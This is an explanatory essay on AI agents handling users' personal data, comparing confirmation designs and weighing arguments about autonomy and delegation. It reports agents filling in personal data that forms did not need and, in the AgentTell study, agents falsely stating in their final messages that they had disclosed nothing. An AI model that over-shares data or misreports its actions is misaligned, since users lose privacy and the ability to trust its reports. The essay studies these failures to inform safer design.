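The address was at least relevant to a pickup, but agents also give out data that their task doesn't need. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, tested five models on 300 ordinary tasks, such as bookings and appointments, in ten mock Android apps. The apps recorded everything the agent typed into a form, even if it later deleted the entry or never submitted the form.

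The researchers divided the user's data into items that the agent could use by default, such as a name, and items that required permission, such as an identity number. A simulated user granted every request, so the test measured how much the agents took when nobody stopped them. It looked for three kinds of excess:

- asking for protected data that the task did not need, such as an insurance number next to a required field for the insurer's name
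- giving a phone number or email address again to an unnecessary extra, such as a "Priority Scheduling" box
- filling in an optional personal field, such as a date of birth between two required fields

The third failure was the most persistent across the models. The table shows how often each model finished its task, and how often it did so while scoring at least 0.7 out of 1 for privacy. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

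| Model | Finished the task | Finished with adequate privacy | Finished tasks that fell short on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% | 31% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% | 56% |

Claude Opus 4.6 finished the most tasks, but more than four in ten of those fell short on privacy. Tang and colleagues explain that a more capable agent reaches more forms and so has more chances to overfill them, while a weaker one can appear to protect privacy because it fails early. The 0.7 threshold is a practical choice rather than an established standard, and newer models have replaced these five. The forms were designed to induce overfilling, so the figures do not measure how often agents overfill forms in ordinary apps.

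A user would have trouble catching these disclosures afterwards. The agent may use the date of birth by default, so it enters it without a prompt, and the booking succeeds. Ordinary apps do not show what an agent typed into each field. Even a user who reads every line of a log would miss the disclosure if it were recorded only as "completed the booking form".

A useful log would list each field the agent filled in, whether the form required it, and who received the information. But it is better to prevent this mistake before the form leaves the device. Many forms mark their required fields in code, so ordinary software could leave optional personal fields blank unless the user had asked the agent to fill them in. If the form does need one of them, it will usually reject the submission, and the agent can then ask the traveler for that item.

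## Comparing four designs on one case

Suppose the traveler now also uses the agent for hotels, shopping and appointments, and it meets 200 requests for personal data a month. For each request, a predictor proposes to share the item or withhold it. The designer can use these proposals in four ways:

1. Confirm everything: the traveler approves or overturns every proposal.
2. Ask when unsure: the agent acts on confident predictions and asks about the rest.
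3. Act alone: the agent acts on every prediction, and the traveler can object afterwards.
4. Refuse alone, ask before sharing: the agent withholds data without asking but never shares any without confirmation.

### The inputs

| Quantity | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | Share of all proposals that are wrong | 14.9% | Measured |
| k | Share of requests that the agent decides alone when it asks only if unsure | 25.9% | Measured |
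| q | Share of those automatic decisions that are wrong | 5.6% | Measured |
| d | Chance that the user catches a wrong proposal | 22% | Measured for over-sharing only |
| r | Chance that the user reverses a wrong action in time | 0% | Assumed |

The first three values come from the predictor that Wu and colleagues tested. A prediction counts as "wrong" if it contradicted the person's own settled choice. With its strict confidence threshold, the predictor left 74.1 percent of requests to the user, or 148 prompts a month in this case.

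The value of d is much less certain. Participants in the same study withheld about 22 percent of the unnecessary items they believed a task needed, and 62.5 percent of those they recognized as unnecessary. The lower figure suits a traveler who trusts the agent's judgment of what a booking needs. Neither figure measures how often people catch a wrong refusal, so using 22 percent for both kinds of mistake is an assumption.

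The values e and d may also describe different kinds of data. Wu and colleagues say that most of their analyses cover only data the task needed. If that includes the test of the predictor, e describes necessary data, while d describes unnecessary data.

Setting r to zero is the worst case for acting alone. The nearest measurement is from Liu and colleagues, whose participants changed 5.1 percent of the settings they had adopted. This is not r, because nobody knows how many of the adopted settings were wrong. People may have corrected every mistake if 5.1 percent were wrong, but at most about a quarter of them if 20 percent were.

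### Counting the errors

The fourth design treats wrongly withholding an item differently from wrongly sharing one, so it also requires the rate of wrong disclosures. Participants wanted to share 69 percent of the items in the predictor's test, which corresponds to 139 of the 200 requests. The predictor would wrongly withhold about 21 of these and wrongly share about 9 of the other 61. Wrong disclosures make up 4.7 percent of all requests, a share we call g.

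| Design | Formula for wrong outcomes | Wrong outcomes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 200·e·(1−d) | 23.2 | 200 |
| Ask when unsure | 200·k·q·(1−r) + 200·(e−k·q)·(1−d) | 23.9 | 148 |
| Refuse alone, ask before sharing | 200·(e−g)·(1−r) + 200·g·(1−d) | 27.8 | 127 |
| Act alone | 200·e·(1−r) | 29.8 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent decides 52 requests alone and gets about three wrong. It makes about 27 wrong proposals on the other 148, and the traveler catches six of them.

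Confirming everything leaves the fewest errors, but the traveler answers 200 prompts to prevent fewer than seven errors, about one per 30 prompts. Letting the system act alone would leave just as few errors if the traveler reversed 22 percent of wrong actions in time, because the two formulas give the same result when r equals d.

The ranking also depends on using the same d for both kinds of mistake. If people never caught a wrong refusal, confirming everything would leave 27.8 errors. The fourth design would leave the same number with 73 fewer prompts.

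### The break-even attention rate

Asking only when unsure leaves slightly more errors than confirming everything, because nobody checks the three automatic mistakes. But fewer prompts may make the traveler more attentive. With r at zero, the two designs tie when attention under the second design reaches

d·e / (e − k·q) = 24.4%.

So the traveler would have to catch a little over 24 percent of wrong proposals instead of 22.

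It is uncertain whether dropping a quarter of the prompts achieves this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

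Suppose the traveler answered a month's prompts in one sitting, and attention fell from 17 to 5 percent after the fiftieth. Attention would average 8.0 percent over 200 prompts and 9.0 percent over 148, and both designs would leave about 27.4 errors. But 200 prompts a month is fewer than seven a day, so this kind of fatigue might never set in. The second design would then have no gain in attention to offset its unchecked mistakes. The experiment also concerned coding commands rather than personal data, and Anthropic used it to justify replacing prompts with its own automatic check.

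The level of attention matters far more than the choice between these two designs.

| Value of d | Where it comes from | Errors, confirm everything | Errors, ask when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| 22% | Participants who thought unnecessary data were needed | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| 28.3% | People who rejected a leaking message for privacy reasons, in the study by Zhang and colleagues | 21.4 | 22.2 |
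| 62.5% | Participants who saw that the data were unnecessary | 11.2 | 13.0 |

The designs never differ by more than two errors, while the last row has over 15 fewer errors than the first. A designer with limited time should therefore work on the wording of the prompt before tuning the confidence threshold. Adding a line such as "the airline does not require this" might move some travelers from the second row toward the last.

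### When users overturn correct proposals

The formulas assume that the traveler never rejects a correct proposal. In Yan's simulated day of agent actions, people who had to judge every action denied 5.9 percent of the necessary ones. If the traveler rejected the same share of the 170 correct proposals, those rejections would add about ten errors. Confirming everything would then leave 33.3 errors, more than if the agent acted alone.

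Some of those denials may have been what people wanted, so 5.9 percent could be too high. But with d at 22 percent, confirming everything beats acting alone only if the traveler overturns fewer than 3.9 percent of correct proposals. If the traveler overturns more than 1.3 percent, asking only when unsure beats confirming everything, even if attention does not improve.

### Weighting errors by harm

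So far, the comparison has treated withholding a seat preference and leaking a passport number as equally bad errors. The rule for asking used invented values of 50 units of harm for wrongly sending a passport number, 4 for a wrong refusal and 1 for a prompt. On that scale, one leaked passport number does more harm than 12 wrong refusals. If the leak counted for 100 units, it would do as much harm as 25 wrong refusals, which is more than the predictor makes in the whole month.

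The next table counts every wrong disclosure as if it revealed a passport number and includes the burden of the prompts. It leaves out correct proposals that the traveler overturns. Wu and colleagues do not say which kind of mistake the predictor makes when it is confident, so the second row is based on the usual mix of mistakes.

| Design | Wrong disclosures | Wrong refusals | Total harm at 50 per disclosure | Total harm at 100 |
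|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 7.3 | 16.0 | 628 | 991 |
| Ask when unsure | 7.5 | 16.4 | 587 | 960 |
| Refuse alone, ask before sharing | 7.3 | 20.5 | 573 | 937 |
| Act alone | 9.3 | 20.5 | 548 | 1,014 |

When a wrong disclosure is weighted at 50 units, acting alone ranks best, and the order of the four designs is the exact reverse of their order by error count. This happens because 127 prompts stop only two wrong disclosures. The fourth design ranks best once the weight exceeds about 62 units, and at 100 units acting alone ranks worst.

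Confirming everything does worse than the fourth design at both values. The two designs let through the same number of wrong disclosures, and the 73 extra prompts prevent only four or five wrong refusals. Preventing those refusals saves 18 units of harm, but the extra prompts add 73.

When attention is imperfect, a prompt is worthwhile only if the chance that the proposal is wrong, times the attention rate d, times the harm exceeds the burden of the prompt. About 7.3 percent of the predictor's proposals to share are wrong, so at 22 percent attention, asking is worthwhile only for disclosures that would do more than 62 units of harm. If a clearer prompt raised attention to 60 percent, roughly what Yan's participants managed with excessive actions, the threshold would fall to 23 units. The agent should then ask before disclosing a passport number, which would do 50 units of harm, but not a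 seat preference, which would do 2.

For this reason, the fourth design is too strict if it covers all data. Most of the 200 requests will be for things like seat preferences and dates, which the agent can share under a standing rule. The design can also withhold data that the user would share. Wu and colleagues' predictor withheld 66.7 percent of the driver's license numbers and 72.2 percent of the personal identification numbers that people were willing to share. If a booking cannot go ahead without such an item, the agent should ask the user rather than refuse silently.

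### How bad a leaked passport number is

Nobody has measured the 50 units, and the true figure depends heavily on who receives the passport number. According to the Australian Passport Office's *data breaches*, nobody else can travel on an exposed Australian passport or use its number to get a new one, but other kinds of identity fraud remain possible. The holder can keep using the passport or replace it. Sending the passport number needlessly to an honest booking service may therefore do almost no harm.

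The bank Revolut was tricked into giving criminals the personal data of several hundred customers. Kitson (2026) reports in *Revolut compensates customers who have to apply for new identity documents* that the bank will pay what those customers spend on replacing their documents. A designer can use these costs to put a price on part of the harm, but they don't cover any fraud or worry that follows.

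*Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, offers a way to rank cases. It scores a breach by the type and context of the data, multiplies this by how easily someone could identify the person, and adds points for circumstances such as malicious intent. The lowest of its four levels covers annoyances such as re-entering information, and the highest covers consequences that people may never overcome. ENISA warns that the scores are not general weights for types of data, so a designer should not copy them into the harm table. They can help decide which disclosures deserve a high value and which a low one. Running the comparison with both a high and a low value will show whether the choice of design depends on the guessed value.

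The burden of a prompt is just as uncertain. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides it into the interruption, the time the person spends answering and the delay to the task, which matters more when the task is urgent. A prompt about an expiring fare might impose a burden of several units rather than one.

Saving time can also conflict with protecting data. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed checkpoints to minimize a task's expected completion time, and cut that time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end. They weighed the time spent checking against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo later steps. This approach suits a wrongly filled spreadsheet but not a disclosure, because an agent cannot take back data it has shared.

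### What to log

A designer can replace these assumptions with records from a pilot, as long as the participants have agreed to the tests.

| Input | What to log |
|---|---|
| e and q | The user's own answer to randomly chosen requests, given before they see the proposal, including requests where the agent was confident |
| k | How many decisions the agent made alone, at which threshold and for which data |
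| d | How many planted wrong proposals the user caught, and how many prompts came before each |
| Correct proposals overturned | How often the user rejected a proposal that matched their own earlier answer |
| r | How many known wrong actions the user reversed, and whether the recipient already had the data |
| Harm | The recipient, whether it erased the data, any later costs, and bookings lost to refusals |
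| Cost of a prompt | Seconds to answer, delay to the task, and prompts left unanswered |

The planted proposals should include wrong refusals as well as wrong disclosures, since the missing figure for refusals could change the ranking. The test system must block any planted disclosure that the user approves.

A month of data from one person is too little to estimate error rates precisely. Estimating an error rate of about 15 percent to within five percentage points takes roughly 195 randomly sampled answers, and each type of data that needs its own estimate needs a separate sample. Designers will therefore have to pool answers from multiple users.

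The log of disclosures has to come from the outgoing requests, not from the agent's account of what it did. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 browsing sessions in which an agent leaked private information through its behavior, for example by opening a help page meant only for premium subscribers. In 34.5 percent of them, the agent reported in its final message that it had disclosed nothing. If that share held for the nine wrong disclosures in this case, a traveler who relied on the agent's reports would have no reason to suspect about three of them, however carefully they read.

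*Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly tells organizations whose staff review AI decisions to record each override and the reasons for it. It suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers misleading information to check whether their input is meaningful. It also asks organizations to document their sampling method and the error rate they will tolerate. Before the pilot, a designer should likewise write down which results would change the design. For example, the team might agree to stop asking about low-harm data if users overturn more than 3.9 percent of correct proposals while still catching only 22 percent of wrong ones.

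## Judging whether a design respects the user's autonomy

The comparison of the four designs treated a leaked passport number as equally bad whether the traveler approved the disclosure or the agent made it alone. Some travelers would disagree. One may prefer their own mistakes to a machine's, and another may distrust even an accurate agent because a company controls it. Both would say that the agent threatens their autonomy, but they mean different things by autonomy, so a design that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

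### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy can mean making the choice oneself, having outcomes match the values one would stand by after thinking about them, or not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls the third non-domination, and argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could turn cruel at any time.

An agent that asks before every disclosure leaves each choice to the user, but the outcome may still go against the user's values. For example, a traveler might approve a booking service's needless request for a passport number when, on reflection, they would have refused it.

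A second agent never asks the traveler to confirm a decision, but it always correctly predicts what the traveler would want after careful thought, so every outcome matches the traveler's values. But if the agent's maker can change its rules and the traveler can neither see nor stop the change, the traveler still depends on the maker's goodwill.

A third agent runs on the traveler's own laptop. Anyone can inspect its code and no company can alter it, so it protects the traveler well against unchecked power. But it follows one crude rule, refusing every request for a passport number, so it keeps losing international flights that the traveler wanted.

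### Decisions that reflect a person's values

It is harder to establish whether an outcome matches someone's values than whether they pressed a button. In *A Value-Centered Exploration of Data Privacy and Personalized Privacy Assistants*, Carter (2022) compares a phone to a home and says that the apps and companies people let in should reflect what they care about. Carter calls privacy decisions that do so "value-centered" and assesses them using the philosopher Suzy Killmister's theory, which divides autonomy into four parts. Carter's example is a person who values their health and is considering a running app that asks for health data.

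| Part of autonomy | What it means for the running app |
|---|---|
| Self-definition | The person's goals and beliefs fit together, such as training for a marathon and spending less time at a screen |
| Self-realization | They think it over, decide to share the data, and then do so |
| Self-unification | Sharing the data fits the value they place on health |
| Self-constitution | They are able and willing to form an intention about their data at all |

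People who mean to refuse but click "accept" out of habit fall short on self-realization, while those too tired of notices to form any intention about their data fall short on self-constitution. An assistant that asks rarely, and about the right things, can therefore increase autonomy by leaving people some attention for the choices they care about.

Carter warns that a design that steers people toward protecting their data can also undermine their autonomy, if they would not want that protection on reflection. This account therefore does not favor privacy as such. A traveler who gladly gives every airline a phone number is not making a mistake, and a protective default that gets in the way has a real drawback, though a small one if the traveler can loosen the setting in seconds.

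No assistant can resolve every conflict between a user's values. Carter describes a person who values both social connections and control and is deciding whether to join Instagram. Either choice goes against one of those values. An assistant could suggest a different app, but Carter concedes that this will not help if all the person's friends use the same one. The flight agent has the same problem when only one airline flies the route.

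### The argument for confirmation

The usual case for requiring confirmation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Control over one's data requires an act by the user.
2. Full automation removes the act.
3. Full automation therefore removes control.

Whether the first premise is true depends on when the act has to happen. An earlier instruction such as "give my name to any airline I book with" also gives the traveler control, but only over the decisions it settles. An objection after a disclosure comes too late. So the premise holds for disclosures that nobody can undo and that no earlier instruction settled.

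The second premise has a similar ambiguity. Full automation removes the user's act at the moment of the decision, but not the user's earlier acts. The argument works only if both premises refer to the same act, and then the conclusion is only that automation removes control over decisions the user has not already settled. This is narrower than what supporters of confirmation usually claim, but it still covers most of what a predictive assistant does, since a prediction is needed only for decisions the user has not settled.

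Even the narrower argument doesn't show that confirmation gives people control. A traveler who taps "Allow" under the words "Submit form?" doesn't know what the tap will do. A supporter could reply that having the final say matters in itself, even when people use it badly, just as adults may ignore good career advice. I see no flaw in that reply, but it applies only when people make a decision, and someone who taps by reflex has hardly made one.

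### The argument for delegation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case on the other side. People often want somebody else to choose for them, Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose*, because they are short of attention or know that they lack information. Many would rather leave their retirement plans to an institution they trust, and some would pay for this. Making them choose anyway overrides what they want, so Sunstein considers it a form of paternalism. Applied to privacy, the argument runs as follows:

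1. Choosing not to choose is itself a choice.
2. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting their choices, including this one.
3. People delegate decisions to lawyers and travel agents without losing autonomy.
4. Delegating privacy decisions to software is relevantly similar.
5. People can therefore delegate privacy decisions to software without losing autonomy.

The first premise is true of people who chose to delegate. Sunstein also includes people who would delegate if asked, but this only predicts what they would choose. A traveler whose new phone came with an assistant already switched on has not yet made that choice.

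The second premise needs a limit. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because that choice ends all later ones. Letting an agent handle a passport number is trivial by comparison, but if the traveler could never withdraw the authorization, it would also take away some later choices.

Human delegation preserves autonomy, as the third premise states, because the person delegating has certain protections. For example, a lawyer owes the client loyalty and has to account for their actions, and the client can dismiss the lawyer and sue if necessary. Without these protections, handing over the decision would look more like giving up control over it.

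The fourth premise is the weakest, because software does not come with those protections automatically. *The Future of Personalized Privacy Assistants* reports on two focus groups with 25 experts in 2023. One participant doubted that a product can have agency at all and suggested asking whether using it reduces our own agency. The comparison with a travel agent is also inexact. Software can record every disclosure it makes, which few travel agents do. But one company's agent may act for millions of people while another part of the company sells advertising to the businesses the agent deals with.

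Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* makes the related argument that constant choosing itself intrudes on people's autonomy by using up their limited mental bandwidth. Its examples are automatic voter registration and school meals. Both are good cases for a default, but people can ignore or later decline what these defaults give them, while nobody can take back data that a default has already shared.

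### Four conditions for delegating

Delegation to software can therefore respect autonomy if the software has protections like those that surround a human agent. There are four main ones.

| Condition | What to check in the flight agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Informed authorization | Does the traveler know which data the agent may share, with whom and for what? | "Manage my trips" turns out to include sending identity documents |
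| Loyalty | Does the agent follow the traveler's interests when the maker's differ? | It releases more data to booking services that pay the maker |
| Revocability | Can the traveler end the authorization quickly, without losing the rest of the service? | Turning off data sharing also cancels existing bookings |
| A way to check | Can the traveler, and someone independent, see what the agent did? | The log says only "completed the booking" |

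Authorization keeps the overall choice with the traveler, and loyalty makes outcomes more likely to match the traveler's values. Revocation and checking limit the maker's power, but each is weak without the other. Without revocation, for example, a traveler could see every disclosure but not stop the next one. Meeting all four conditions doesn't make an agent's click valid consent under EU law, which has its own requirements.

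The experts in *The Future of Personalized Privacy Assistants* suggested ways to meet each condition. Precise instructions limit how much the agent can decide, while "protect my privacy" leaves it a lot to interpret. For loyalty, some proposed a duty to act in the user's best interest, modeled on the protected relationship between accountants and their clients in Germany. Another expert worried about people who delegate and then forget about it for twenty years, and wanted the software to remind them. Experts also proposed weekly summaries in which users could rate the agent's decisions.

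Those summaries would help people who read them, but many will not, so the check should not depend on the user alone. An independent auditor who samples the agent's disclosures also protects the traveler who never opens the log, much as a bank's auditors protect customers who throw away their statements.

### Whether people want control

Colnago, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Informing the Design of a Personalized Privacy Assistant*, interviewed 17 people about three kinds of assistant: one that would notify them of data collection, one that would recommend a decision, and one that would decide for them. The interviewees weighed their desire for control against the fear of overload, whereas supporters of confirmation often assume that people want to decide for themselves. The researchers recommended letting users configure the level of automation. The interviews can reveal people's reasons,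 but 17 are too few to show how common each reason is.

Larger surveys suggest the assumption is true of some people. In *Investigating How Users Imagine Their Personal Privacy Assistant* (Stöver, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), 636 people in Germany designed an assistant for app permissions. They used a slider to set its automation from 1 (none) to 101 (full). The average was 54, but the answers formed two clusters, with few near the average. When the researchers split the sample near the middle of the scale, the 277 people who wanted to be closely involved averaged 23.5, and the 344 who wanted less involvement averaged 78.5.

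Guessing which group a new user belongs to would be unreliable, because age, privacy knowledge, motivation, privacy concerns and interest in technology together explained only about a tenth of the variation. The people who wanted more automation still cared about privacy. On a seven-point scale of concern about control over their data, they averaged 5.47, compared with 5.81 for the others.

People's answers also change with the number of decisions. In *Decide Yourself or Delegate*, Marky, Stöver and colleagues (2024) asked 1,126 people to rank the three kinds of assistant for smart home devices. In general, 41 percent put the recommending assistant first, 35 percent the notifying one and 23 percent the one that decides. More than half ranked the deciding assistant last. The most common objection, which 211 people raised, was that they wanted to make conscious decisions.

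The participants ranked the assistants again in 18 scenarios, which combined two places (their own home or a friend's), three kinds of data (video, audio and biometric data; shopping behavior; or presence in a room) and three daily request rates.

| Requests per day | Ranked the deciding assistant first | Allowed the data collection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About a third | 45.7% |
| 25 | 49.4% | 41.7% |
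| 100 | 61.4% | 36.6% |

With 100 requests a day, a clear majority of participants preferred to let the assistant decide. The study's abstract says that participants "exclusively" preferred full automation once decisions came more than about once an hour, but "exclusively" refers to the most common choice within groups of similar users. Nearly four in ten participants still preferred another kind of assistant at the highest number of requests.

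As requests became more frequent, people delegated more decisions but allowed less sharing. An assistant that treated a wish for fewer prompts as permission to share more would do the opposite of what these users wanted.

None of the three assistants would refuse requests automatically and ask the user only before sharing data, so some participants who supported automation may have just wanted fewer interruptions. One participant wrote that notifications would have been more attractive if ignoring a request meant refusing it.

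### An experiment with agents that ask selectively

The surveys asked about imagined assistants, but for *Autonomy Matters* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 450 Americans use a language-model agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either at a work meeting or while planning a family trip. Participants first supplied real personal information, including three items they did not want the others in the chat to know.

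The researchers varied how the agent used information and when it asked for confirmation, which gave nine groups of 50 people. Depending on the group, the agent used all the information regardless of the participant's wishes, used it but left out the private items, or used none of it. It asked before sending every message, never asked, or asked only when a detector flagged something sensitive.

Zhang and colleagues report that selective asking reduced privacy concern and increased trust, compared with asking every time. Their regression results support this only for the agent that ignored people's wishes. The following table shows the summed coefficients for each type of agent, with both outcomes on seven-point scales.

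| How the agent treated personal information | Change in privacy concern | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Used it, including the private items | −0.79 | +0.49 |
| Used it without the private items | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Did not use it | +1.03 | −0.10 |

For the agent that used no personal information, selective asking was associated with about one point more concern. The agent probably found little to ask about and sent nearly everything without checking, which would have worried people who couldn't tell that this was safe. Selective asking thus seems to reassure people mainly when the agent would otherwise leak personal information.

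Feeling in control is also different from catching leaks. All 150 people whose agent ignored their wishes saw it use at least one item from their own private list, yet 37 percent noticed nothing sensitive. Of the 50 who received selective prompts, 34 noticed something sensitive and 28 removed something. Of the 50 who had to approve every message, 31 noticed and 30 removed something. These counts are too close to support the paper's claim that selective prompts aid oversight.

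The test also favored the detector, because the researchers replaced 11 participants for whom it had missed sensitive items and given no correct warnings. Real users of such an agent would include people like them, who would go on trusting a detector that didn't warn them.

### Why stated wishes and behavior both mislead

People who say they want control may not use it. Yan's participants who chose to be asked, for example, then approved excessive requests. Nobody in the survey by Marky and colleagues had to handle 100 requests a day. If they had, some who expected to delegate might have kept making the decisions themselves, and others might have given up after an hour.

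Carter describes two explanations for the "privacy paradox," the gap between people's stated privacy preferences and their choices. One is that the choices reveal what people really want. The other is that biases and manipulative design distort the choices, and Carter finds the evidence for this much stronger. The German cookie experiment supports the second explanation, since the pre-ticked boxes reversed nearly all the answers but cannot have changed visitors' values.

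When Stöver and colleagues asked users how an assistant should learn their preferences, 33.8 percent preferred that it ask them questions, and only 7.1 percent wanted it to learn automatically from their existing permissions. Interviewees said that their past behavior did not necessarily reflect their wishes.

A better test of a level of automation combines the two kinds of evidence. People would use it for a month, see a sample of its decisions and what each one disclosed, and then say whether they want to keep it. Their answer would rest on experience, and they would at least know what they were approving.

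### When the assistant's maker profits from disclosure

An assistant's maker may earn more when users share more. Freiberger warns that vendors' incentives could lead a privacy agent to serve the vendor instead of the user, and ordinary people seem aware of this risk. When Stöver and colleagues asked participants who should develop their assistant, 28.1 percent chose a national hackers' association, 26.9 percent a national university, and 0.3 percent Facebook.

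An expert in *The Future of Personalized Privacy Assistants* thought manipulation would be less likely if users or a nonprofit organization covered the costs. That would help, but a company can charge a subscription and still profit from users' data. Separating the assistant business from the data business is a stronger remedy. Another expert pointed to the EU's Data Governance Act, under which a data intermediary cannot be the same entity that commercializes the data. A similar rule could apply to assistants.

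Requiring confirmation does not remove the company's conflict of interest, because the company still decides what the prompt mentions and which button to highlight. It can do harm with either confirmation or full automation, although a prompt at least gives the traveler a chance to notice.

An auditor can test an agent's loyalty to the user by sending it identical requests from two invented booking services and having the test system list one of them as the maker's commercial partner. If the agent releases more data to the partner, or recommends "allow" more often, the maker should explain why.

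### What the assistant has to know about its user

The profile an assistant builds is itself sensitive, and Carter points out that a record of someone's values would be especially useful to advertisers. Some people object to recommendations for this reason. In the survey by Marky and colleagues, users with a lot of privacy knowledge and at least moderate motivation tended to prefer plain notifications, which require no profile.

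Besides storing the profile on the user's device, a maker can use federated learning, which Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe. Each device trains a model locally, so the assistant can learn from many people without collecting their decisions in one place. This is safer than a central database, but an attacker may still be able to work out from a trained model whether a particular person's data went into it. Differential privacy can add further protection by adding random noise so that no single person has much influence on the result.

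The objection is more serious for some designs than for others. An agent that follows the rule "ask before sending my passport number" has almost no information about the traveler, while one that infers the traveler's wishes from years of messages has a great deal. Designers should therefore try written rules first and build a profile only for decisions where it noticeably improves predictions.

### Losing practice and being held to the past

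People who never make privacy decisions may get worse at making them, though none of these studies followed people long enough to measure such a decline. Sunstein accepts that helping people learn and develop their own preferences and values can be a reason to make them choose. Clicking through prompts is a poor way to practice, however. Marky and colleagues suggest that recommendations could teach people with little privacy knowledge, particularly if the advice came from privacy experts instead of the user's own past choices. An agent could also leave the first decision of each new kind to the user, with a short explanation, and take over only after that.

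Predictions can also tie people to their past preferences. Suppose a traveler has approved all forty of an agent's requests to send itineraries to a spouse, and then the couple separates. The agent will predict with high confidence that the traveler would approve the next request, even though the traveler no longer wants to share itineraries. Some of the experts in *The Future of Personalized Privacy Assistants* feared a "filter bubble" of this kind, in which a person's preferences are never challenged and stop developing.

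Settings that people choose by hand also go out of date. If the traveler had switched on itinerary sharing years ago, the agent would still be sending the spouse every booking. The objection is therefore a reason to make authorizations expire and let the latest choice override all earlier ones, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer manual control. The traveler should also be able to say "forget what you learned about sharing with this person" without retraining the agent on everything else.

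Carter proposes that the assistant occasionally send "exploratory notices" to check whether its profile still fits the user. They should come at random times, and not so often that they push people toward a change. For the separated couple, even a monthly notice could come too late, so the traveler needs a quick way to stop all sharing of data such as location and travel plans at once.

### Limits that better choices cannot replace

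The legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that individual choices can protect privacy, even when people choose well. He calls the present approach "privacy self-management." He argues that people deal with too many organizations to manage their privacy with each one, a problem an assistant could help with. He also argues that the harm often comes from combining data, which people cannot foresee when they decide whether to share each piece.

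Suppose the flight agent requests a wheelchair at the airport, books an accessible hotel room and has a pharmacy deliver to the hotel. The traveler may be content with each disclosure, but a data broker that obtains all three can infer an illness the traveler has told nobody about. The agent could track its disclosures and warn about such combinations, but it cannot account for data the broker has bought elsewhere.

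Solove concludes that privacy law should focus on how organizations use, keep and share data, and rely less on giving people more control. A law that let the hotel use the accessibility request only to assign a room would protect both this traveler and travelers who approve everything. It would also reduce the harm an agent's mistakes could cause.

Such limits can be paternalistic if they stop people from sharing data they want to share. But a limit on what the hotel may do with the request leaves the traveler free to make it, so this objection applies much less to rules on use than to bans on disclosure. Carter, who designs tools for individual choice, also concludes that these tools have to work alongside regulation. But regulation can fall short too, and Carter cites early evidence that tracking by Android apps had not significantly changed after the GDPR took effect.

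### Who sets the level of automation

People differ so much that it makes sense to let them choose how much the assistant does alone, but this setting needs a default, and whoever picks it decides for the many users who will keep it. Each added setting raises the same question. For example, if the maker lets software recommend a level, somebody has to decide how strongly it should recommend and whether it may act when the user doesn't answer.

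Sunstein suggests a compromise called "simplified active choosing," in which people are asked to choose but may accept a default instead. This respects both those who want to choose and those who do not, but it leaves open what the default should be.

Sunstein's general criteria give reasons for both defaults and active choice in privacy decisions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, he thinks personalized defaults may well be right if the people who set them are informed, capable and trustworthy, while diverse preferences are a reason to let people choose. Privacy preferences are diverse. But in *Active Choosing or Default Rules*, Sunstein (2014) also sees a strong case for a default where the subject is complex and unfamiliar and mistakes could do serious harm, and data sharing fits that description well.

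One way to end the regress is to pick the starting level that leaves people most able to choose differently later. An agent handling passport numbers would then withhold them until the traveler confirms, because the traveler can loosen that setting later but cannot retrieve a number the agent has already sent.

The timing of the question also matters, because at installation the traveler has seen none of the agent's decisions and can only guess. After two weeks of confirming them, the traveler knows how often the agent asks and how good its proposals are. Interviewees in Stöver and colleagues' study were willing to accept more automation once the assistant had learned their preferences. Marky and colleagues similarly suggest that knowledgeable users help decide when the assistant should stop asking and act on its own.

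Researchers who study these preferences do not always propose designs that follow them. Marky and colleagues recommend that assistants make no automatic decisions in users' own homes, because they consider homes more private. Yet their participants allowed data collection more often at home than at a friend's, and for their own homes, most groups of users preferred the assistant that made decisions automatically. The recommendation may still be wise, but it replaces the users' judgment with the designer's, and a company that does this should say so and explain why.
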